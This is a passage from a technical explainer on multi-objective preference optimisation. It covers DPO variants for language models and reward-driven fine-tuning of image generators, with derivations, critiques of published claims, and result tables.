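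With PAMA, He and Maghsudi trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 GPU. They compared the method with a fixed weighted sum and with Sener and Koltun's approximation of MGDA. The tests paired longer responses with positive sentiment on GPT-2, humour on GPT-2 XL and harmlessness on LLaMA-2 7B. PAMA had the best overall results in all three, while the MGDA approximation was often unstable and made both rewards worse on GPT-2 XL. The weighted sum increased length on GPT-2 XL but barely improved humour. It may have failed to handle a conflict between the two objectives, or the length reward may have varied more and dominated the total. Normalising each reward separately would address the second problem without changing how the gradients are combined.

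## What can be learned from pairs on which the labels disagree?

The gradients of different objectives often conflict because the training labels conflict. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*. In BeaverTails, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree on 54% of pairs. In HelpSteer, a collection of rated chatbot answers, labels disagree on 12% of pairs when three objectives are compared and on 18% when five are compared.

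### A disagreement acts as a soft label

Suppose answer $y_1$ wins on objective 1 and answer $y_2$ wins on objective 2. Let $m$ be the policy's margin for $y_1$, the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss when $y_1$ is the preferred answer. The loss for objective 1 is $-\log\sigma(m)$ and the loss for objective 2 is $-\log\sigma(-m)$. Their weighted sum and its derivative are

$$L(m)=-w_1\log\sigma(m)-w_2\log\sigma(-m),\qquad L'(m)=\sigma(m)-w_1$$

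The loss is therefore lowest when the policy's preference probability for $y_1$, $\sigma(m)$, equals $w_1$, the weight on objective 1. The margin at that point is $\ln(w_1/w_2)$. With equal weights, this is zero, which is also the margin at the start of training, so the pair only pulls the policy back if other pairs move it. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the target margin is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A single label that was wrong a fifth of the time would have the same effect. Researchers call a target probability such as 0.8 a soft label. When the labels agree on a pair, no finite margin minimizes the loss.

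The gradients of the two losses point in exactly opposite directions, so even RACO can't improve both objectives on this pair alone. Li and colleagues describe the losses themselves as opposites, with $L_1=-L_2$, but that can't be right, since both losses are positive.

The soft label does not reflect how much better each answer is. Suppose $y_1$ scores 0.1 points higher than $y_2$ on helpfulness and 5 points lower on harmlessness. At equal weights, the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards has a margin of $0.5\times0.1-0.5\times5=-2.45$, which strongly favours $y_2$, but the weighted DPO loss with one label per objective is lowest at a margin of zero. More annotators would only partly correct this. If their choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss would be lowest at a margin of −1.02, because it averages probabilities instead of rewards.

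The loss also depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. If one answer gives dangerous instructions and the other is a bare refusal, training on this pair does not train the model to refuse politely and offer safe information, whatever the weights. The model might still learn this from other pairs.

### Leaving the conflicting pairs out

The simplest response is to discard the conflicting pairs. Li and colleagues tested how much harm these pairs do by training on subsets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They used MODPO, a method described below, and DPO soups, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters. The Pareto fronts worsened as the share of conflicting pairs rose. At 90%, DPO soups barely improved on the model before alignment.

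But the subset with 90% conflicts also had only a tenth as many agreeing pairs as the subset with no conflicts, so the decline could come from a shortage of useful pairs rather than from damage by the conflicting ones. Training on only those agreeing pairs would have distinguished these explanations.

Removing conflicts also narrowed the range of trade-offs the models covered. This is because the labels for the two objectives are identical when no pair conflicts, so DPO soups trains two models on the same data. Only conflicting pairs provide information about which objective should take priority. This fits the artificial example of Agnihotri and colleagues, in which policies trained only on agreeing pairs missed large parts of the front.

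Jang and colleagues compared filtering with other approaches, including their own method, MCDPO, on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Every model in the table trained on the same number of pairs, about 180,000. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which automatic scorers rated the trained model above the original.

| Method and training pairs | Aesthetics | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS | Average of six scorers |
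|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 62.6 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 67 |
| DPO, agreeing pairs only | 84.1 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79 |
| DPO, conflicting pairs only | 57.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 61.9 | 59 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 91.8 | 57.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 | 81 |
| MCDPO, conflicting pairs only | 83.2 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 77 |

Filtering raised DPO's average by 12 points. Part of this gain probably comes from extra information, since ordinary DPO used only the human choice while the filter also used four automatic scores. Those four scorers were also among the six used to judge the results, but the gain holds on the other two, ImageReward and MPS, which were not used in training. Filtering is a strong option for a developer who has plenty of pairs and wants one good model rather than a range of trade-offs.

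### Adding the size of the other rewards

An early method, Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), corrects the soft label's indifference to size. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from the equation that DPO uses to express the reward through the best policy, with the weighted sum $\sum_iw_ir_i$ in place of the single reward. They solve it for the reward on one objective, $k$, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula for the labels on that objective. The rescaling constant cancels, as in DPO. If $m$ is now the policy's margin for the preferred answer $y^+$ over the rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

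$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big(m-\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\big(r_j(x,y^+)-r_j(x,y^-)\big)\Big)\right)\right]$$

Training uses preference labels for objective $k$ only, and reward models supply the differences on the other objectives. In the example with gaps of 0.1 and 5 points, a label that favours $y_1$ for helpfulness has almost no effect at the start, because the expression inside the sigmoid is already 5. For a label that favours $y_2$, the expression starts at −5, so the label has a large effect. If annotators choose $y_1$ 52.5% of the time, as a gap of 0.1 implies, the two effects balance at a margin of −2.45, the target that the weighted DPO loss missed.

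Zhou and colleagues relabelled 10,000 BeaverTails pairs with two existing reward models, then scored the trained models with the same rewards. Across six weightings, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and consistently better than those of DPO soups and the weighted DPO loss. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning one objective at a time helps with noisy labels, but the missing reward sizes are another likely reason. MODPO needed 4.0 GPU hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning.

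MODPO again beat reinforcement learning at training models to answer questions from Wikipedia passages. This evidence is weaker because the reward models that guided training also scored the answers.

The published version of MODPO trains its reward models once and uses them for every weighting, contrary to Chen and colleagues' objection that it needs separate reward models for different weightings. The policy does need a new training run for each weighting, and $w_k$ can't be zero because the loss divides by it.

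AMoPO, which Chen and colleagues used as a baseline for RACO, needs neither a reward model nor a reference model. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, use the average log-probability per token as the reward. For each objective $k$, they rewrite the prompt as $x_k$ to include the objective's name and a score, and then minimise

$$-\sum_k\alpha_k\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x_k)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x_k)\right)$$

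The preferred answer $y^+$ is the same for every objective, even if it is worse on some of them. The labels therefore never conflict in the loss, and the model can learn that $y^+$ is worse on an objective only from the score in the prompt.

AMoPO sets the weights $\alpha_k$ by drawing a number for each objective from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the token probabilities, then applying a softmax to these numbers. The weights usually stay close to equal because the means lie between 0 and 1. For example, draws of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give weights of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37.

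This may explain why fixed equal weights did nearly as well on smaller models. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, the sampled weights raised the win rate from 57.6% to 58.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 63.6% to 63.9% for one with 14 billion. The gain was larger at 32 billion parameters, from 65.3% to 69.3%. AMoPO also scored 5.7 points higher than MODPO at 7 billion parameters and 8.2 points higher at 14 billion. These tests measure overall quality, so they don't show whether AMoPO offers better trade-offs between its objectives.

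### Telling the model which objective each answer wins on

Multi-reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), from Jang and colleagues, stops opposite labels from cancelling by giving the model the labels as an input. For each pair, it builds an outcome vector $\gamma$ with one entry per objective, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If $m_\gamma(a,b)$ is the policy's margin for image $a$ over image $b$ when it receives $\gamma$, the loss is

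$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m_{\gamma}(a,b)\big)+\log\sigma\big(m_{-\gamma}(b,a)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose image $a$ is prettier but image $b$ matches the prompt better. The model learns to favour $a$ when given "aesthetics win, match lose", and $b$ when given the reverse. It therefore learns from the pair what each outcome looks like, without learning that a poor match is desirable. After training, a user can ask for a win on every objective.

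The model needs extra layers to use the vector, and these are first trained with supervision on preferred images. MCDPO also randomly sets some of the vector's entries to a tie during training, so that an easy objective doesn't dominate the others. Without this step, the aesthetic win rate rose to 96%, but the CLIP win rate fell to 49%.

Jang and colleagues argue that the trained model recovers a separate reward for each objective, combined as $\sum_iw_i\gamma_ir_i$. The loss cannot guarantee this, because it contains no weights $w_i$. The outcome vector also determines with certainty which image should win, so any scoring rule that orders the pairs correctly fits the labels. The evidence for separate rewards has to come from experiments. On held-out pairs, the model's implicit reward ranked the winner higher 55% to 66% of the time, depending on the objective, compared with 50% for guessing.

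The image results show that MCDPO learns much more from conflicting pairs than DPO does. Trained on these pairs alone, it averaged 77%, compared with 59% for DPO. It also did well when asked for a win on every objective, a combination that never occurred in this training set. However, its lead over filtered DPO is small, and it was about five points worse on CLIP.

Not all of MCDPO's gain over ordinary DPO comes from resolving conflicts. When Jang and colleagues gave their conditional model only the human choice, so no objectives could conflict, it averaged 73.5%, which accounts for nearly half of the improvement from 67% to 81%. The likely causes are the extra layers, the supervised stage and the way the model generates images. At each denoising step, the model compares its predictions for "win" and "lose" and moves further in the winning direction, which ordinary DPO can't do.

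The same mechanism lets a user change the balance after training. Asking only for aesthetics gave win rates of 95.8% for aesthetics and 49.3% for CLIP. Asking only for CLIP gave 76.5% for aesthetics and 59.0% for CLIP, still below the 60.4% that ordinary DPO reached on CLIP. The best compromise was 90.6% for aesthetics and 59.6% for CLIP, which came from asking for a tie on aesthetics in the first 25 denoising steps and a win in the last 25.

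### Giving each objective its own output layer

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, separate the objectives inside a language model by giving it one output head per objective. They call this method Multi-Action-Head DPO (MAH-DPO). A head is the final matrix $W_i$ that turns the network's internal state $h$ into a score for each possible next token. All heads start as slightly different copies of the model's original head. Each preference pair then trains the shared network and the head for that pair's objective.

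On a conflicting pair, one head can favour $y_1$ while another favours $y_2$. The opposing gradients still meet in the shared network, so the separation is only partial. To generate text, the user chooses weights and adds the heads' scores:

$$\sum_iw_iW_i^\top h=\Big(\sum_iw_iW_i\Big)^\top h$$

The right-hand side shows that mixing the scores is the same as averaging the matrices, so a developer who settles on fixed weights could merge the two heads. This would avoid the 13% increase in delay and 7% increase in memory that Shen and colleagues measured with two heads.

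They tested the method with Llama-3.1-8B on pairs for which the helpfulness and honesty labels disagree. Separately trained reward models scored the answers.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| DPO on the pooled labels | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| DPO soups | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| MAH-DPO, helpfulness head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| MAH-DPO, honesty head | 0.605 | 0.360 |
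| MAH-DPO, equal weights | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Pooling the labels was clearly harmful. The soft-label derivation doesn't predict this, because equal numbers of opposite labels should keep the model near its starting point. The harm may arise because the loss constrains only the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so noisy updates can lower both probabilities, leaving more probability for answers worse than either.

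The differences between the other methods are much smaller. The two heads also differ little, by at most 0.016 on either objective. In a separate test on mathematics problems, accuracy was 73.5% with the accuracy head and 72.7% with the head for engaging explanations. Most of what the model learned must therefore be in the shared network, and changing the weights afterwards has only a modest effect.

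### Writing a better answer

None of these methods adds an answer that is better on both objectives. Li and colleagues do this with Self-Improvement towards Pareto Optimality (SIPO), which has five steps:

1. Train one DPO model for each objective.
2. For each prompt with conflicting labels, write new answers by mixing the models' token probabilities at several weightings.
3. Have the models review each answer's faults on every objective and revise it.
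4. Keep an answer only if the trained models, and merged versions of them, all score it above both original answers. If several pass, keep the one with the highest average score.
5. Train each model to prefer the new answer to both originals.

The new pairs have no conflicting labels, because the new answer is meant to be better on every objective. The quality of the filter therefore matters a great deal. In the experiments, leaving out the filter hurt results more than leaving out the revision step.

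With Llama-2-7B, SIPO achieved a better Pareto front than MODPO, DPO soups and the weighted DPO loss on both BeaverTails and HelpSteer. Li and colleagues report average gains on BeaverTails of 2.1 points in the helpfulness reward and 3.0 in the harmlessness reward. SIPO also beat the method it uses to generate its answers, which mixes the original DPO models without further training. This comparison is fairer because both generate text in the same way.

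The new answers were better on both objectives on HelpSteer, but not on BeaverTails. On HelpSteer, their average rewards were 6% higher for correctness and 27% higher for level of detail than the better of the two original groups. On BeaverTails, they were much more harmless but about 12% less helpful than the answers that annotators had preferred for helpfulness. The filter relies on the trained models' own scores, which evidently differ from those of the independent reward models.

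Even so, most of SIPO's gain over mixing the original models on BeaverTails was in helpfulness, so it can't come simply from copying answers that are better on both objectives. A test by Li and colleagues does link the gain to the conflicting labels. When they replaced pairs whose labels already agreed, SIPO brought no improvement and sometimes made the results worse.

### What each method needs

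| Method | Separate reward models | New answers | Change the trade-off after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted DPO loss | No | No | No |
| DPO on agreeing pairs | No | No | No |
| MODPO | For all objectives but one | No | No |
| AMoPO | No | No | No |
| MCDPO | Only to fill in missing labels | No | Yes, through the requested outcomes |
| MAH-DPO | Only to fill in missing labels | No | Yes, through the weights on the heads |
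| SIPO | No | Yes | Yes, by mixing the models |

The choice also depends on whether the annotators labeled each pair for every objective. Filtering, MCDPO and SIPO need a label for every objective on the same pair, and AMoPO needs a score for each objective. The weighted DPO loss, MODPO and MAH-DPO can learn each objective from different pairs, so they also suit datasets with one label per pair, such as HH-RLHF. MCDPO can fill in missing labels with automatic scorers, but then its outcome vectors are only as accurate as those scorers.

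## How are several rewards used to train an image generator?

MCDPO trains an image generator on a fixed set of labelled pairs. Developers can also have the generator make new images during training and use reward models to score them. If a reward is differentiable, training can follow its gradient directly, which is fast but makes flaws in the reward model easier to exploit.

### From noise to image

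Generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Let $x_0$ be an image and $x_1$ an array of random noise of the same size. The network sees mixtures $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tx_1$ and learns to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and repeatedly moves a short distance $h$ the other way, until $t=0$:

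$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

*LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes 25 such steps during training and 50 for evaluation. The early steps mostly determine the layout, and the late ones add detail. Only the starting noise is random, so the finished image is a differentiable function of the network's parameters.

### Sending a reward's gradient back through the steps

By the chain rule, the gradient of a reward $r$ is $\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$. The reward model supplies $\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}$, the response of the score to each pixel. The other factor comes from the generator. Take a generator with only two steps, from $t=k$ to $t=j$ and from $t=j$ to 0. Let $D_k$ and $D_j$ be the derivatives of the network's two predictions with respect to its parameters, and let $M_j$ be the derivative of the later prediction with respect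 to its input $x_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}=-(k-j)\,D_k-j\,D_j+j(k-j)\,M_jD_k$$

The first two terms give the direct effect of changing the network's prediction at each step. The last term, which Liang and colleagues call the nested gradient, appears because a change at the earlier step also changes the input to the later one.

With 25 steps, the gradient for the first step passes back through the 24 later steps, each of which multiplies it by a matrix. If every matrix stretched the gradient by 20%, it would grow about 80-fold. Computing the gradient also requires the network's intermediate values at every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps.

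For a weighted sum of differentiable rewards, the trainer can add the weighted pixel gradients and backpropagate through the generator once. Each reward's influence then depends on how steeply it changes with small changes in the pixels, which may differ from how much it varies between sampled images. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation, as GDPO does, therefore wouldn't necessarily balance them. Liang and colleagues lowered the learning rate for one reward model, HPSv3, because its gradients were so large.

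### Shortcuts

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by keeping only the state at the start of each step and recomputing the network's intermediate values during the backward pass. This requires roughly one more forward run. The gradient is unchanged, so it can still explode.

Truncation avoids both problems by sending the gradient through only the last few steps. DRaFT-K uses the last $K$ steps. DRaFT-LV uses only the last one, and adds fresh noise to the finished image several times to get a steadier gradient estimate. ReFL stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there in one step, and scores the prediction. None of these methods trains the early steps effectively, so the layouts stay close to those of the original model. DRTune reaches early steps, but it removes the nested gradient.

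LeapAlign keeps part of the nested gradient. It first generates an image with all 25 steps and picks two random times $k>j$ along the way. It then makes one leap from $x_k$ to time $j$ and another from $x_j$ to time 0. The leaps land slightly away from the states that the full process reached, so the method adds the difference back as a constant:

$$x_j=\hat x_{j|k}+\text{stopgrad}\big(x_j-\hat x_{j|k}\big),\qquad \hat x_{j|k}=x_k-(k-j)\,v_\theta(x_k)$$

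In LeapAlign, the reward model scores the real finished image, but the gradient passes back through only two steps. The method also multiplies the nested gradient by 0.3 and gives more weight to leaps that end close to the real states.

Liang and colleagues trained Flux on a single reward, HPSv2.1, which predicts human preferences. The table compares LeapAlign with DRTune and with MixGRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GenEval uses fixed rules to check whether an image has the right objects, colours and positions. The GenEval column comes from separate runs on similar prompts, in which all three methods used HPSv2.1 as the only reward.

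| Model | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux before training | 0.308 | 22.79 | 1.05 | 65.4% |
| MixGRPO | 0.369 | 23.52 | 1.62 | 72.3% |
| DRTune | 0.388 | 23.52 | 1.36 | 71.0% |
| LeapAlign | 0.409 | 23.71 | 1.51 | 74.2% |

LeapAlign and DRTune did not train on PickScore or ImageReward, which were used only to evaluate them. MixGRPO trained on both, along with HPSv2.1, but LeapAlign still scored higher on PickScore. LeapAlign also scored higher than MixGRPO overall on GenEval, though lower on counting (72.5% against 80.0%). All methods trained for the same number of iterations, but their computing time may have differed.

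Without the nested gradient term, LeapAlign still reached 0.406 on HPSv2.1, so nearly nine-tenths of its lead over DRTune came from other parts of the method.

### Training on reward values alone

Some useful rewards have no gradient. For example, *APEX* (2026) includes a reward for legible text, which a program computes by reading the words in the image and counting how many letters differ from the words in the prompt. Reinforcement learning can use this score, but it requires the probability of each image, and flow matching involves no randomness after the starting noise.

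Flow-GRPO (2025) solves this by adding fresh noise $z$ at each step. For small steps of length $h$, the update becomes

$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z$$

The expression $x_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the starting noise $x_1$. Each step removes a little extra of this estimated noise to offset the new noise it adds, so the overall distribution of images stays the same. The next state now has a normal distribution with a known mean and variance, which gives the probability ratios that GRPO needs. The rest of the method works as it does for a language model.

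This approach accepts any mixture of rewards, but it learns from a noisy comparison between whole images, even when a reward model could supply an exact gradient. Direct training requires every reward to be differentiable. Liang and colleagues leave non-differentiable rewards to future work and suggest training a differentiable network to predict them. The generator could then exploit that network's errors as well as the original reward's. One could also add a direct gradient for the differentiable rewards to a reinforcement learning gradient for the rest, but the two gradients differ in scale and noise, so the nominal weights would be a poor guide to each reward's influence.

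### When scores rise and images get worse

A reward model is reliable only on images similar to those it was trained on. Its gradient points towards whatever raises the score fastest, which may be a texture or a colour cast that no person would like. Reinforcement learning can also reinforce such features, but only after the generator happens to produce images that have them.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used direct gradients to train Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, which makes an image in four steps, with CLIP as the only reward. They also tracked three other scorers: ICT, which measures how well an image reflects its text, and HPS and HP, which predict human preferences.

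| Scorer | Use | Change after 200 steps | Change after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Training | +3.40% | +7.27% |
| ICT | Held out | +0.26% | +6.16% |
| HPS | Held out | −0.08% | −2.78% |
| HP | Held out | −0.05% | −4.38% |

The fall in HP, about 0.034, is large given that the average HP scores of all the methods Ba and colleagues later compare lie within 0.005 of one another.

It isn't always possible to tell from the scores which reward is responsible. In another test, human experts saw reward hacking begin at step 200 and blamed HPS, which tends to cause over-saturated colours and vertical stripes. For the prompt that Ba and colleagues followed, the CLIP score fell from 0.288 at step 100 to 0.159 at step 500, while ICT rose from 0.784 to 0.866. But HPS also fell, from 0.256 to 0.224, so the reason for blaming it is how the images looked, not a rising score.

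The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The best checkpoint of the CLIP-only model had almost the same HP score as the original model. Trainers can also penalise distance from the reference model, or stop rewarding an image once its score is high enough. LeapAlign does the latter with the loss $\max(0,\lambda-r)$. When Liang and colleagues raised the threshold $\lambda$ from 0.55 to 0.95, the model lost 7% of its gain on the training reward, HPSv2.1, but 22% of its gain on PickScore and 26% on ImageReward, which were not used in training.

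Adding more rewards can help because an image that one scorer wrongly rates highly may score badly on another. The protection is incomplete, though, since a weighted sum of all four rewards also deteriorated as Ba and colleagues continued training.

### Choosing images that no other image dominates

Parrot (2024) and CaPO (2025) use Pareto dominance to decide which images to learn from. Parrot generates a batch of images for each prompt, finds those that no other image dominates, and applies reinforcement learning to them. It also uses a network that expands the prompts. CaPO first calibrates each reward by replacing an image's raw score with the expected share of the original model's images that it would beat. This puts all the rewards on a common scale. CaPO then takes its training pairs from the Pareto fronts of several reward models.

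Dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change which images Parrot selects. The drawback is that selection discards most images when there are few rewards and rules out too few when there are many. If the rewards are unrelated, a batch of 24 images contains on average about four non-dominated images with two rewards and about 12 with four. Some of these will score very well on one reward and poorly on all the others. Neither method lets a user change the balance between rewards after training.

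### Moving a batch towards its best images

Ba and colleagues use the non-dominated images as targets for the rest. Their method, PG-OT, has an offline and an online stage. Before training, it makes 50 images for each prompt, scores them and keeps the non-dominated reward vectors. During the offline stage, it finds new images that these vectors dominate and matches them to the targets by optimal transport, the cheapest way of moving one distribution onto another:

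$$\min_{\gamma}\sum_{m,j}\gamma_{mj}\,\big\|R(y_m)-R(x_j)\big\|^2$$

Here $R(x_j)$ is the reward vector of a new image, $R(y_m)$ is a target, and $\gamma_{mj}$ is the amount matched between them. The transport cost is the training loss, and its gradient passes through the reward models and the last two denoising steps. In the online stage, the targets for an image are the reward vectors in the current batch that dominate its own. A single image has only one possible transport plan, so if the targets count equally, this stage pulls the image's rewards towards the average of the targets. The squared distances also make the loss depend on the scale of each reward, whereas dominance does not.

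Ba and colleagues argue that earlier methods caused reward hacking because their loss, $C-\sum_kw_kR_k$, uses one global target $C$ for all prompts, even though some prompts allow higher scores than others. This can't be quite right, because $C$ is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The problem is that training on this loss keeps raising the scores without any limit. The offline stage of PG-OT stops at scores that the original model reached without any reward training.

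PG-OT also drops rewards that seem to damage the images. GPT-4o checks the images every 100 steps, and if it finds signs of damage, training returns to an earlier checkpoint and continues without the reward it identifies as the cause. This removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, leaving ICT and HP. ICT and HP were also the best at predicting human choices, with accuracies of 87.6% and 88.5%, compared with 72.9% for HPS and 60.3% for CLIP. However, both come from earlier work by Ba and colleagues, as does one of the two datasets used to measure these accuracies.

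The table shows the share of images that scored higher than the original model's on ICT and HP, the share that scored higher on all four training rewards, and the share that scored lower on all four. The last column gives the result when ten annotators compared PG-OT with each rival on 300 prompts.

| Method | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four | PG-OT preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
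| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61.3% |
| Weighted sum of all four (2:3:2:3) | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 79.6% |
| Separate target for each reward | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 68.8% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% | – |

The human judgements are the strongest evidence that PG-OT produces better images. PG-OT also had the highest averages on three held-out scorers, though the gains were small (ImageReward, for example, rose from 1.150 to 1.181). But PG-OT finished training on only ICT and HP, while the weighted sum kept the two weaker rewards throughout. Training on HP alone also came closest to PG-OT in the human comparison. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping poor rewards rather than from optimal transport. A weighted sum of only ICT and HP would have tested this.

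### ParetoSlider: putting the weights into the generator

PG-OT produces one model with one fixed balance between the rewards. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson et al., 2026) trains a single generator that takes the weight vector $\omega$ as an input, so a user can move a slider between, say, a photograph and a sketch. MCDPO also lets users steer between rewards, but it is trained with inputs that record wins, losses and ties, while ParetoSlider is trained with continuous weights.

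In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a small network turns the reward weights $\omega$ into a vector that is combined with the signal for the current denoising step. A second network adds a correction to the image features in every block of the generator. Both networks start with outputs close to zero, so they barely change the original model at first. Each training prompt gets random weights, sometimes with all the weight on one reward so that the model also learns these extreme cases. The model then generates a group of images with those weights, and each reward is normalised within the group.

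The update comes from DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that needs no probabilities for the denoising steps. It adds noise to a finished image and asks the network for the velocity $v$ that leads back to it. Let $v_{\text{old}}$ be the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the network, and let $\delta=v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}$. The loss for reward $m$ with advantage $A_m$ is

$$\mathcal L_m=\rho_m\|v_{\text{old}}+\beta\delta-v\|^2+(1-\rho_m)\|v_{\text{old}}-\beta\delta-v\|^2,\qquad \rho_m=\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{10}A_m$$

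where $\beta$ is a constant that controls the size of the update. A good image has $\rho_m$ above one half, which pulls the network towards it, and a bad image pushes the network away. ParetoSlider computes this loss for each reward and minimises $\sum_m\omega_m\mathcal L_m$, which is a form of late combination.

Computing the losses separately turns out to make no difference. Expanding the squares gives

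$$\sum_m\omega_m\mathcal L_m=\|v_{\text{old}}-v\|^2+\beta^2\|\delta\|^2+\frac{2\beta}{5}\Big(\sum_m\omega_mA_m\Big)(v_{\text{old}}-v)\cdot\delta$$

so one loss with the weighted sum of the advantages would give the same update. DiffusionNFT also clips advantages at 5, which could have broken this equality, but no advantage in a group of 24 images can exceed 4.8. All of the difference between early and late combination therefore comes from normalising each reward separately.

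This explains what Golan and colleagues found when they compared early and late combination using rewards for photorealism and sketch style. Both methods traced a similar Pareto front, but the points from early combination were less evenly spaced, and at intermediate weights its images tended to collapse towards photorealism. Suppose photorealism scores vary three times as much as sketch scores within a group. Early combination with equal weights then favours the same images as late combination with weights of 0.75 for photorealism and 0.25 for sketch style. Early combination can still produce a balanced image, but only with weights of 0.25 for photorealism and 0.75 for sketch style. Late combination makes the slider easier to use without clearly extending the range of results. The evidence is limited to plotted fronts and example images, since Golan and colleagues give no hypervolumes comparing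 the two methods.

The results include hypervolumes for comparison with other methods. The fixed-weights method uses five separate models, each trained with DiffusionNFT on a different weighted sum of the rewards. Flow-Multi trains one model on the non-dominated images of each batch, much as Parrot does. Prompt rewriting has a language model add phrases such as "photorealistic" to the prompt. The numbers in brackets show how many of a method's settings were not dominated by any other setting, from the same method or another.

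| Method | Photorealism and sketch | Following an edit and preserving the image |
|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 (5 of 5) | 0.574 (5 of 5) |
| Prompt rewriting | 0.827 (2 of 3) | 0.459 (3 of 3) |
| Flow-Multi | 0.683 (1 of 1) | – |
| Stronger text guidance | – | 0.561 (3 of 4) |
| Fixed weights | 0.435 (2 of 5) | 0.516 (4 of 5) |

The sketch task used two training rewards. One was PickScore, with a request for a photograph in its prompt, and the other was a sketch score based on a classifier and the lines in the image. The evaluation used CLIPScore for photorealism and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL for sketch style. CLIPScore was not fully held out, because the starting checkpoint had already been trained on it. The editing task used a Qwen2.5-VL score and CLIP similarity to the source image as training rewards, and VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o, as the held-out evaluator.

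Combining the rewards late probably does not explain ParetoSlider's large lead over fixed weights on the sketch task, since the version that combines them early had a similar front. The lead may arise because the fixed models used raw rewards with different spreads, so most of the five weightings may have ended up near the same end of the front. Golan and colleagues did observe these models collapsing towards the dominant reward. Five fixed models with separately normalised rewards would be a fairer comparison. ParetoSlider's leads over prompt rewriting on the sketch task and over text guidance on editing are small for an evaluation on 100 prompts, and neither of those methods needs reward training.

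### APEX: changing the weights during training

*APEX* chooses the weights automatically. Like GDPO, it normalises each reward separately, but it then normalises the weighted sum within the group instead of over the whole batch. This keeps the updates the same size when the weights change, but it loses an advantage of GDPO, which left the outputs nearly tied in the earlier example with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. The second normalisation in APEX would widen the gap between them again.

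The weights come from a priority for each objective:

$$\Psi_k=\frac{\|g_k\|}{\sum_l\|g_l\|}\times\Big(1+\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l\neq k}\min(0,\cos\phi_{kl})\Big)\times\Big(1+\max\Big(0,\frac{U_k-\bar R_k}{U_k}\Big)\Big)$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of objective $k$, $\phi_{kl}$ is the angle between two gradients, $\bar R_k$ is the current average reward and $U_k$ is an estimate of the highest achievable one. An objective gets higher priority if its gradient is large, if it conflicts little with the others, and if its average reward is far below the estimated maximum. A softmax turns these priorities into weights. With the default settings, the weights often stay close to equal. For example, if four objectives have equally large gradients and no conflict, and only one still has half its range to cover, that objective gets a weight of 0.27 and each of the others 0.24.

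The tests used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and four rewards: text accuracy, PickScore, an image-quality score called DeQA, and an aesthetics score. Here, "equal weights" means running GRPO on the raw weighted sum of the rewards.

| Model | Text accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Text reward only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
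| PickScore only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 |
| Equal weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

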